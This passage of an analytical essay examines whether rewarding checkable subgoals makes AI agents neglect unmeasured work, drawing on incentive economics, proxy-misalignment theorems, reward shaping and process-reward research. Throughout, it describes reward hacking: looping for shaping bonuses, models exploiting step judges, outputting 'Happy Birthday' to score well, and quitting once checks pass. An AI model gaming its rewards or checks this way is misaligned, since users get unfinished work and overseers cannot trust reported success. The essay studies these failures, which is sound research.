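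The crowding-out result would carry over to AI agents only if passing one check made an agent do less towards the rest of its purpose. This could happen without any feeling of satisfaction, because an agent has to decide at some point that a task is finished, and a row of passed checks might lead it to decide too early. To test this, an experimenter could give the same agent the same partly finished work and remaining budget, and vary only whether a message reports that the first subgoal has passed. If the agent did less of the remaining work after seeing that message, it would be behaving like the people who treated one success as a substitute for the next.

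The larger goal's visibility would matter only if an agent could also lose sight of that goal. A subagent may never have seen it. A single agent may still have the user's request in its context (the text the model can read as it works) but give it little weight after a long series of tool calls. In either case, restating the larger goal should reduce the neglect. If the agent neglects the same things however prominently the larger goal appears, the cause must be something else, such as a habit acquired in training.

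## Work that no subgoal covers

People can knowingly neglect part of a job. University professors know that teaching matters, but as Kerr (1995) points out in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, universities reward them almost entirely for research, so a professor who can't do both well has good reason to neglect the students. A reward for one part of the job and too little time for all of it are enough to explain this neglect, without forgetting, fatigue or self-deception.

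Kerr, who first published the article in 1975, also describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company also hoped its annual raises would encourage good performance, but they produced good attendance instead. Most people got 4% and the best got 5%, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise.

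According to Kerr, managers make these mistakes partly because they like simple numerical standards and partly because some kinds of work are easier to see than others. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that an organization often has to serve two contradictory goals, and may be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. Most of Kerr's examples, like Sears and the Pinto, include no comparison with a different reward. One exception compares American soldiers in World War II, who went home when the war was won, with those in Vietnam, who went home when their tour of duty ended. Kerr thinks this helps explain why soldiers in Vietnam disobeyed orders more, but the two wars differed in many other ways. Economists have since built models in which only the reward changes, though these models simplify the people in them.

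### One supply of effort

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure performance on only some of them. The worker decides how much attention *t* to give each task, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + …). Because the cost depends only on the total, giving more attention to one task raises the cost of attention to every other task. The worker doesn't mind working up to some limit, and will do that much for a fixed wage. Within that limit, the worker doesn't mind how the attention is divided and is willing to divide it as the employer wishes.

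Suppose the worker's limit is ten hours, split between two tasks that together produce a value of √(*e*₁ × *e*₂), where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the hours spent on each, so neither task is worth anything without the other. On a fixed wage, the worker spends five hours on each, as the employer asks, and produces a value of √25 = 5. The employer then adds a bonus for each hour's output on task 1, but can't measure task 2. Each hour on task 2 now costs the worker a bonus, so the worker spends all ten hours on task 1 and the value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0. A one-cent bonus would have the same effect, because the worker has no reason to prefer task 2.

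The same worker does five hours of unmeasured work without the bonus and none with it. The argument about AI agents requires this kind of comparison, but the difference here is the reward. The job consists of the same two tasks in both cases, so dividing it doesn't cause the loss of unmeasured work.

The tasks also have to compete. For a teacher whose pupils take a test of basic skills but not of higher-order thinking, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus on the tested skills. Leaving out a term for risk, it is

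*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value of a little more attention to basic skills and to thinking, *C*₁₂ is how much attention to basic skills raises the cost of attention to thinking, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly that cost rises as the teacher does more of it. If the two compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than *B*₁, perhaps even negative. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than *B*₁. Whether a reward for the measured part harms the rest therefore depends on the job.

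### Weak incentives and separate jobs

In the ten-hour example, the employer's best policy is to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this more generally for a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and the job is worthless without care. If the owner pays any bonus for finishing on time, the builder spends no hours on care. If the owner imposes any penalty for finishing on time, the builder spends no hours on punctuality. A fixed fee lets the owner ask for the best mix of care and punctuality.

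This may explain why homeowners rarely pay bonuses for finishing on time, while they are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and quality is easier to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the reason could also be that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would nullify the deadline.

Strong incentives work well when the measure covers nearly the whole job. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, mentions a car windscreen installation company that switched from salaries to pay per windscreen. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted workers who benefited from it. Gibbons treats this as an exception, since few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

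An employer can also put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job with strong incentives, and the rest into another job with weak ones. For example, one teacher could drill basic skills for a bonus while another taught creative thinking on a salary. The employer can't split the work this way when the measured and unmeasured parts belong to the same action. If a worker paid for speed hurries, nobody else can add the missing care afterwards. Corts (2007) concludes instead that it may be better for several workers to share poorly measured tasks. For example, if a sales team both sells to a customer and looks after that customer's orders, the company can reward the team for a result that depends on both.

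Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider banning activities that compete with the unmeasured work. Many offices forbid personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of working hours. The coding agents in the library experiment could have had a similar ban on building the table's functions into the demo page.

These results suggest a problem with contract-first decomposition, which keeps splitting a task until every piece has a check. If part of a task needs care or good judgement that no check can measure, the multitask model implies that this part is better given to an agent that isn't rewarded for passing any checks. Tomašev and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that hard-to-verify work needs a highly trusted agent or human oversight.

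### Distortion as an angle

George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that rewarding anything other than the employer's real objective generally falls short of the best result, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Baker later proposed measuring how distorted a reward is by the angle between what the employer rewards and what the employer values, an idea he set out most fully in a 2002 paper.

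Gibbons gives a version with two tasks. The worker puts efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂ into them, at a personal cost of ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂². The employer gets a value of *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ but pays a bonus *b* on each unit of the measure *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. The worker's best choice is *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂. So the size of the bonus determines how hard the worker tries, while the measure determines how the effort is divided. If θ is the angle between the arrows (*f*₁, *f*₂) and (*g*₁, *g*₂), then

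cos θ = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (|*f*| |*g*|),

where |*f*| and |*g*| are the lengths of the arrows. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the square of this cosine is the share of the best possible surplus (value minus the cost of effort) that the employer can achieve with the best bonus, leaving risk aside.

Suppose a unit of effort is worth 3 on task 1 and 4 on task 2.

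| What the employer rewards | Angle | Best bonus | Effort on tasks 1 and 2 | Surplus | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks, weighted 3 and 4 | 0° | 1 | 3 and 4 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Both tasks, weighted equally | 8° | 3.5 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 12.25 | 98% |
| Task 1 only | 53° | 3 | 3 and 0 | 4.5 | 36% |

Leaving out a task does far more harm here than getting the weights slightly wrong. Even a crude check on a neglected part of the purpose may therefore help a lot, if it measures something close to what the user wants.

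But a large angle doesn't show that the reward caused any neglect. In this version the worker does nothing without a bonus, so task 2 gets no effort whether or not the employer rewards task 1. Rewarding task 1 alone is bad compared with the ideal but better than offering no reward. Gibbons warns that the cost formula leaves out competition between tasks for attention, which caused the damage in the ten-hour example. The angle can also exaggerate the loss. In an example of Budde's, where work on either task makes the other easier, the simple formula puts the surplus at 50% of the best possible, but the true figure is 75%.

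Gibbons also explains why a measure can track the purpose closely and still be bad to reward. A company's profits and its share price both rise and fall with the economy, so they may be highly correlated. But a manager paid on this year's profits has no reason to make investments that pay off later. Similarly, agents that pass more tests may generally write better software, because more capable agents do better at both. But a developer couldn't use that correlation to predict what a given agent will do once it starts working towards the tests.

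### The incomplete-proxy theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that pursues an incomplete goal without limit. The model describes the world by *L* attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep increasing. The agent maximizes a proxy that counts only some of them.

If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a counted one, so the process wouldn't have settled.

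Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the agent will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. It does so whichever attributes the proxy counts, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions. Each further gain in a counted attribute must bring less utility for the resources it uses, with the benefit shrinking towards zero.

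Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system to illustrate the problem. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot total more than 100. If the system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

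How far utility falls depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, for a total utility of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. But a platform that began with 3 for each, or 12 in total, would still end up better off. Utility can fall without limit only if an omitted attribute has no minimum.

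I expect three of the theorem's assumptions to matter most for AI agents: how far the omitted part can fall, how long the agent keeps optimizing, and whether sacrificing the omitted part helps with the counted part.

An agent that neglects a program's structure can do only limited damage, far less than one with access to a company's live database could. Most agents also stop after a few hours, perhaps while optimizing the proxy still does more good than harm, and the theorem doesn't show when that changes. Neglect also doesn't always free up useful resources. Messy code may save an agent time today but make the next feature's tests harder to pass.

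A proxy can also fail when it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that the theorem covers only proxies that omit attributes, and they find that catastrophic proxies can exist even when every attribute counts. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches and agrees with its designers about three of the four possible settings, but ranks the fourth, which causes a crash, as the best. The example shows that such an agent could pass a test of general agreement, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an agent.

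*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a failure more directly related to subgoals. If a proxy gives even a small reward for being at an intermediate goal, an agent may do best by staying there and never finishing. This happens only if the agent can keep collecting the reward, so a check that gives its reward only once would avoid it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes prevent the disaster. The agent could hold every omitted attribute constant, although it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Or a person could regularly revise the proxy to count whatever matters most at the time. Utility then improves at each stage, if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for the person to react.

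Splitting a task into subgoals can work like this second remedy if someone reviews the unfinished work and chooses each new subgoal to fix what has been neglected. The subgoals then act as a proxy that keeps changing. A checklist written at the start and never revised is a fixed proxy, which is the case the theorem covers.

### Incomplete contracts

People routinely manage to work under incomplete instructions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have gaps like these because nobody can foresee every contingency, some are too expensive to write down, and a court can't verify others. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect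 to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in an AI system's rewards for much the same reasons.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a person hired to carry boxes across a room. Both are rewarded for each box, and neither the reward nor the contract covers the vase that later appears in the way. The robot knocks the vase over, but the person walks around it because law and custom add an implied term to the contract. A person who breaks the vase may lose the job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

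Language models have an advantage over that robot because they learn from a vast amount of writing about what people expect of each other. But in the library experiment, one coding agent wrote tests without being asked only when it had no official tests to run. So an agent may be able to infer an unstated requirement and still not act on it when a check is available.

### What is scarce for an AI agent

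A user may limit an AI agent's time or its tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which largely determine the cost of running it. If the agent reaches the limit while still repairing failed tests, the unchecked work gets neglected, as it did in the ten-hour example. Space in the context is also limited, and long error messages can crowd out details of the user's request.

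If an agent stops with most of its budget left, a shortage of budget can't explain why it neglected work that no subgoal covers. Unless a developer penalizes it for using tokens, the agent also has no equivalent of the way effort gets harder for a worker the more they do.

Most checks on agents are also pass-or-fail, unlike the bonus in the model. Suppose task 1 needs six hours to pass and further work on it earns nothing. An agent that otherwise follows the user's wishes has four hours left for task 2, and the value is √24, or about 4.9, instead of 0. If passing takes nine hours, the value is 3, and if it takes five or fewer, nothing is lost. The value falls to zero only if the agent treats the passed check as the end of the job. Gibbons notes that a worker paid only for clearing a hurdle has no incentive to continue after clearing it. That is a drawback when the job has only one task, but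 with several it frees time for the others.

An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by giving the same agent the same visible checks and varying only its budget. If a limited budget is the problem, the unchecked work should improve as the budget grows, but a larger budget won't help if the agent stops once the checks pass.

The comparison with employees also needs an equivalent of the bonus. Nobody pays an AI agent while it works, so any preference for passing checks has to come from its instructions or training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system, unlike an employee, in principle shares its designer's goal. A conflict arises when the reward it receives differs from what the designer intended.

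### An agent that also cares about the purpose

The collapse in the ten-hour example depends on a worker who doesn't care about the result. If an agent instead cares about both the reward for task 1 and the value √(*e*₁ × *e*₂), the outcome depends on how much weight it gives an hour's reward compared with one unit of value.

| Weight of an hour's reward, relative to a unit of value | Hours on tasks 1 and 2 | Value |
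|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 4.98 |
| 0.75 | 8 and 2 | 4 |
| 1.33 | 9 and 1 | 3 |

An agent that cares about the purpose avoids the collapse, but the reward still shifts effort away from task 2. A small shift does almost no harm, and even a larger one can be worthwhile if the reward makes the agent work longer. With an 8-to-2 split, each hour produces 0.4 units of value, so the reward is worthwhile if it increases the total from ten hours to more than 12.5.

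One way to make a worker care about a business is to sell it to them, so that they keep whatever it earns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the equivalent for an AI system would be giving it the complete human utility function, but specifying that function is the original problem. They suggest a partial version, in which a system that tags photographs for a social network is also rewarded for the network's wider success. Offensive tags would then reduce its reward even if nobody had thought to prohibit them.

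An employer can also hire people who already care about the work it can't measure well. In the economic model in *Misaligned Agents* (2026), firms do best to choose managers this way, and can then offer them strong incentives for the rest of the job. A firm that does this isn't relying entirely on luck, though Kerr would call it "only a fortunate bystander". If the same holds for AI agents, then the more reliably an agent pursues the parts of a goal that aren't checked, the more safely its user can give it demanding checks.

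## Subgoals that interfere with one another

The employer in the ten-hour example could have prevented the loss by measuring both tasks. But splitting a goal can make the result worse even when someone measures every part correctly, because the quickest way to finish one part may make the next part harder. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

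### A learner made of parts

A reinforcement learner tries to find the *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns the most total reward. If the reward comes only after a long series of actions, it is hard to work out which of them led to it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses this by splitting the learner into parts. An upper part chooses a subgoal, and a lower part learns to reach it and gets a separate reward for doing so. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as delegation within a single agent.

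Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, found that a learner that divided its task into parts settled on a policy much faster than one that didn't, provided each part could ignore information irrelevant to it. For example, a robot's route planner can usually ignore what the robot is carrying. When the parts couldn't ignore anything, Dietterich's method did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse.

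### The nearest door

Dietterich distinguishes two ways in which a policy can be optimal when a task is divided into subgoals. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most reward of all the policies that fit that division. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each part achieves its own subgoal as well as possible, given how the parts below it behave.

Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave a room with two doors and reach a spot in the next room. Suppose the robot loses one point for every step and the distances are as follows:

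| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the destination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far door | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The first subgoal is to leave the room, and the second is to reach the destination. The part responsible for the first subgoal picks the near door because it loses 3 points that way instead of 6. The other part then takes the shortest path from there. Each part meets its subgoal optimally, with every step counted, but the journey takes 15 steps instead of 10. This policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. The division causes the loss here, because a learner with the undivided goal would choose the far door once it had learned the distances.

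In the subscription review, an agent told to export each tool's usage report might similarly save them all as PDFs because that takes one click, then spend an hour copying the numbers into a spreadsheet.

Designers accept recursive optimality because it lets each part learn its job independently of the larger task. A part that learns to leave a room can be reused for any journey that starts there. But this independence also causes the mistake, because the best door depends on where the robot is going.

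One remedy is to make the first part's reward depend on which door it uses. If the near door leads to a further loss of 12 points and the far door to a further loss of 4, the part compares a total loss of 15 with one of 10 and picks the far door. The estimates of these further losses don't have to be accurate. The far door is only three steps further away, so the part will choose it as long as its estimated further loss is more than 3 points smaller than the near door's.

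Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin for finding those estimates. It starts with guesses, trains the parts, uses the results to correct the guesses, and trains the parts again. It eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it can take as long as solving the undivided problem. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out another option, giving a part the relevant facts about the larger task. The part that leaves the room could then learn which door to use for each destination, though it would have more to learn.

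Dietterich notes that the problem disappears if a subgoal can end in only one way, but this helps only if whoever wrote the subgoal chose the right ending. If the subgoal is "go to the near door", the journey takes 15 steps however well the parts work together. The resulting policy is still hierarchically optimal, because no policy that follows this division into subgoals can do better.

### How much a poor division costs

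The two-door room shows that a loss is possible, but it doesn't show that such losses are common or large. In Dietterich's experiments, a crude pass-or-fail reward for each subgoal worked very well. *SCOPE* (2025) found that, in a text game about crafting items, subgoals designed by hand raised the success rate by only 2% over subgoals written by a language model. The game is simple, and a bad subgoal might do more damage in a task where mistakes are hard to undo.

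*Hi-Agent* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained two models to operate a phone together. One writes the next instruction, such as opening the browser, and the other performs the tap or swipe. The second model gets a reward of 1 for carrying out the instruction and 0 for failing. The first model's reward also includes another model's rating of whether the instruction is likely to help with the whole task. This rating is a rough substitute for the estimates attached to the two doors. Wu and colleagues considered calculating such values properly but judged it too computationally demanding and unstable.

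Their pair of models completed 87.9% of the tasks on one benchmark, compared with 71.9% for an earlier agent that chose actions directly from the screen. The two systems were also trained differently, so dividing the work may not explain all of the difference. Each instruction also covered only one action, so the second model had little room to finish in the wrong place.

### Progress that repeats

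Badly defined subgoals can also trap an agent in a loop. In another version of Dietterich's example, the robot can walk back into the first room, and the subgoal for the second room counts as complete if the robot either reaches the destination or leaves the room. From most places in the second room, a door is closer than the destination. The robot therefore walks out, the part that controls it in the first room sends it back, and it never reaches the destination even though both parts keep meeting their subgoals. Dietterich fixes this by counting the second subgoal as complete only at the destination, but warns that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in complicated tasks.

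A reward for progress can have the same effect in a learner with no separate parts. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Half of each circle took it towards the goal and earned a reward, and the other half brought no penalty.

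Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simplified version in which the bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the bicycle can score more by circling than by reaching the goal. For example, a step forward earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains a point and can be repeated indefinitely.

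*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing happening in a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for collecting items along the course, and it circled a small area collecting the same ones instead of finishing the race.

### Bonuses that cancel

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do it without changing the best policy. The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, such as a rough estimate of how much progress the agent has made. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the bonus

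*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Ng and colleagues proved that adding *F* to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1, so that a reward counts the same whenever it comes and the bonus is simply the change in potential. Suppose the bicycle rides from A to B to C and back to A, and these places have potentials of 0, 3 and 6. The bonuses are +3, +3 and −6, which add up to zero. They would do so for any potentials, because

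[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel out. Each of the three steps still loses a point, so the loop now loses 3 points in total and the bicycle is no longer rewarded for repeating it.

Over a whole run, the potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only the first and last. If the last is always zero, the bonuses add exactly −Φ(start) to the total. The total for every run from the same starting point changes by the same amount, so the best run remains the best. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, gives a short proof that this also holds with discounting.

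*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any potential, even an inaccurate one, provided that in tasks of limited length every end state has a potential of zero. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several common learning methods, adding these bonuses is equivalent to starting the learner with different initial guesses about which actions are good. A bad potential is therefore like a bad initial guess, which can slow learning but is eventually corrected by experience.

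Designers can therefore reward subgoals safely. Klassen's slides describe a grid in which an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is minus the estimated number of steps remaining, based on how many subgoals the agent has completed. If the trip should take about 40 steps, the potential starts at −36, rises by 8 with each flag, and reaches 0 at the goal. The agent gets extra reward at every flag, but no route can earn more than 36 points of it in total.

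Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy score highest in some environments. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but a designer has to know something about that environment to rule out harm.

Given these results, the third step of the argument against checkable subgoals holds only in some cases. Dividing a goal can produce a worse result than leaving it whole, even with perfect checks. But the loss comes from the choice of subgoals or rewards, and a different choice can avoid it.

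However, shaping bonuses wouldn't fix the robot's choice of door. Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for whatever reward the learner already has, and the first part's reward covers only the steps inside the room. The near door is the best choice under that reward, so it would still be the best choice with the bonuses. For the same reason, shaping can't restore anything the final reward leaves out.

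### Why language-model agents rarely qualify

Yang and colleagues report that developers usually train language models with γ = 1 and a single reward at the end. This avoids the problem because there are no bonuses to cancel. But developers also add rewards for length, format, readability, step-by-step progress and the like, and Yang and colleagues warn that the model can exploit each one.

Ordinary partial credit doesn't satisfy the theorem, because it lets an agent that stops after four of five subgoals keep the reward for those four. The theorem requires every end state to have a potential of zero, so the agent would have to lose all of that reward when it stops.

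Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and each of its five subgoals earns another 0.2. A cautious method always completes four subgoals but never the task, for an average of 0.8. A riskier method completes everything 30% of the time, earning 2 points, and otherwise completes nothing, for an average of 0.6. Training would favour the cautious method, even though the user wanted the task finished. Rewarding each subgoal only once stops an agent from repeating it endlessly for more points, but doesn't solve this problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about one-time bonuses, and adds that repeated ones can encourage an agent to put off finishing.

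Permanent credit can also penalize good work that takes an unexpected route. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) had a language model write subgoals for tasks on websites, then compared subgoal completion with task success. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded at the task. But only 60% of the successful runs had completed every subgoal, partly because the agent sometimes found a valid way around one. The paper claims that its milestone rewards are guaranteed not to bias the agent against the final goal, but it also acknowledges that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical for such tasks and that its own method doesn't meet the strict conditions.

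In some systems, a language model writes the reward. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), two well-known examples, Text2Reward and Eureka, use bonuses that don't have the required form and can change which policy is best when the model gets the reward wrong.

Using a model to score progress during training causes another problem if its scores change. *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential changes along with the policy, whereas *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that changing potentials are safe. Both can be right, because whether the guarantee holds depends on how the designer calculates the bonus. The bonuses still cancel if the designer adds a score when the agent reaches a state and subtracts the same score when it leaves.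 But if a grader gives the state 6 points on arrival and the designer subtracts a revised score of 4 on departure, the agent keeps 2 points.

Even a bonus of the right form may lose its guarantee in practice. *TACO* uses such a bonus, but it only estimates how good each state is, and its training method rescales rewards by comparing groups of attempts. The paper therefore treats the theorem as support for its method rather than as a guarantee about the trained agent. The theorem also concerns the policy that is best in the long run, and developers may stop training well before a model learns it.

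An agent working through a checklist in its prompt usually receives no reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It can still choose the near door if it treats each passed check as the end of that step. But if the rest of the plan is in its context, it can look ahead to the 12 steps on the other side.

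## Training agents on rewards for steps and checklist items

Training could weaken that habit of looking ahead. If a developer rewards a model for passing individual checks over thousands of practice tasks, the resulting agent may aim for the next check even when it can see the whole plan. Researchers call rewards for intermediate steps *process rewards*. The developer could instead use an *outcome reward*, which is based only on the final result. Either kind can make a model neglect part of its task, and with process rewards the risk depends heavily on how the developer combines the scores.

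### From scoring steps to scoring answers

In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found more drawbacks to rewarding results than to rewarding steps. They trained models on school mathematics problems and counted both wrong final answers and right answers reached through at least one faulty step.

| What the training rewarded | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
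|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| High scores from a judge that had learned from final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Good individual steps, after imitating human solutions | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The model rewarded for final answers reasoned badly about three times as often as the one rewarded for steps, but its final answers were only slightly worse. The figures for faulty steps are rough, since the 12.4% falls to 2.1% if two annotators have to agree on an error and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

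How Uesato and colleagues used the step scores probably matters. At each step, their system generated 96 candidates, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The model then learned to imitate the finished solutions. The system didn't add up the scores across steps, so the model couldn't get more reward by taking extra steps.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made a stronger case for step feedback, but for training judges, which are models that score solutions. Judges trained on ratings of each step clearly outperformed judges trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8%. But when a judge only picks the best of several solutions, the model that wrote them isn't being trained, so it can't learn what the judge overrates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025),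 a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that step judges are often better for choosing between solutions, but that in training, outcome rewards can do better and models may severely exploit step judges.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had reached a similar view when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version rewarded only for correct answers and the right format. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which judge individual steps, and gave up on them for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. The model being trained also learns to exploit the judge, so developers have to keep retraining the judge.

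Only the first two reasons are specific to steps. DeepSeek also did not use learned judges of final answers for reasoning tasks. It later used a learned judge of helpfulness, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore proposes checking steps with ordinary programs instead of learned judges. This makes the checks harder to fool, but not necessarily more complete. For example, a program can confirm that a step returned a number without checking whether it was the right number to look for.

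### When easy steps add up

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a more specific problem with step scores. In reinforcement learning, each step normally gets credit for its own score plus all the scores that follow. Suppose a model writes three planning steps and three calculation steps, makes a mistake in the second calculation, and receives these scores from a judge:

| Step | Judge's score | Credit if scores add up | Credit based on the weakest step |
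|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Plan 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Plan 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Calculation 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Calculation 2 (wrong) | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Calculation 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If training adds up the scores, it makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, even though the solution failed. The model could also raise its total from 2.0 to 4.7 by adding three more planning steps that bring it no closer to an answer.

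Cheng and colleagues instead credit each step with the lowest score from that step onward, and give no credit to steps after the weakest one. In the example, every step up to the mistake loses credit. Extra planning doesn't help, because the weakest score is still −0.8.

They tried both rules on the same mathematics model and also trained it on final answers alone. These are its average scores on five benchmarks:

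| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, added up | about 30 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 |
| Weakest step | 49.3 |
| Weakest step, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

When the scores for the parts were added together, training collapsed after 25 steps, a much worse result than rewarding only final answers. The model learned to plan without solving anything, and also rewarding final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. Another way of rewarding the parts worked about as well as rewarding only final answers, and reached the same accuracy in around 30% as many training steps. Almost all of the mixed reward's lead over final answers alone came from one benchmark, so it is less impressive than it looks. On two other models, the lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points.

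Scoring by the weakest step has a loophole too. If the model in the example had stopped after its plan, its weakest score would have been 0.9. In a similar failure, after 270 training steps on step scores alone, the model began answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The judge scored each step without access to later steps, so it gave these harmless replies high scores. The 49.3 in the table is the model's best score during training, from before this failure. Adding final-answer scores for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

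Liu and colleagues point out that a step score can measure either whether the step is correct or how much it improves the chance of a right final answer. The judge in these experiments was trained on human ratings of correctness, and the remark "Happy Birthday" is not incorrect. A score for contribution should be close to zero for such a remark. But estimating a step's contribution usually means finishing the problem many times from that point, which takes a lot of computing power.

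### Rewards for using tools and completing stages

An agent's steps are often actions, such as running a search. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide which of two long answers was better, using search tools to check the facts. They rewarded correct decisions and added a reward for appropriate tool use only when the decision was correct, a condition called a *gate*.

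They then varied the reward to test each part. Without any reward for tools, the model searched too little, guessed from memory and performed noticeably worse. With the tool reward but no gate, it searched too much, because good tool use earned points even when the final decision was wrong. For example, if a correct decision earns 1 point and good tool use earns 0.5, a model that searches well but decides wrongly gets 0.5 without the gate and nothing with it. Doubling the weight of the gated tool reward made no significant difference, so the gate seems to matter more than the size of the reward. The evidence is limited because this model only judges other models' answers, a much narrower job than most agents have.

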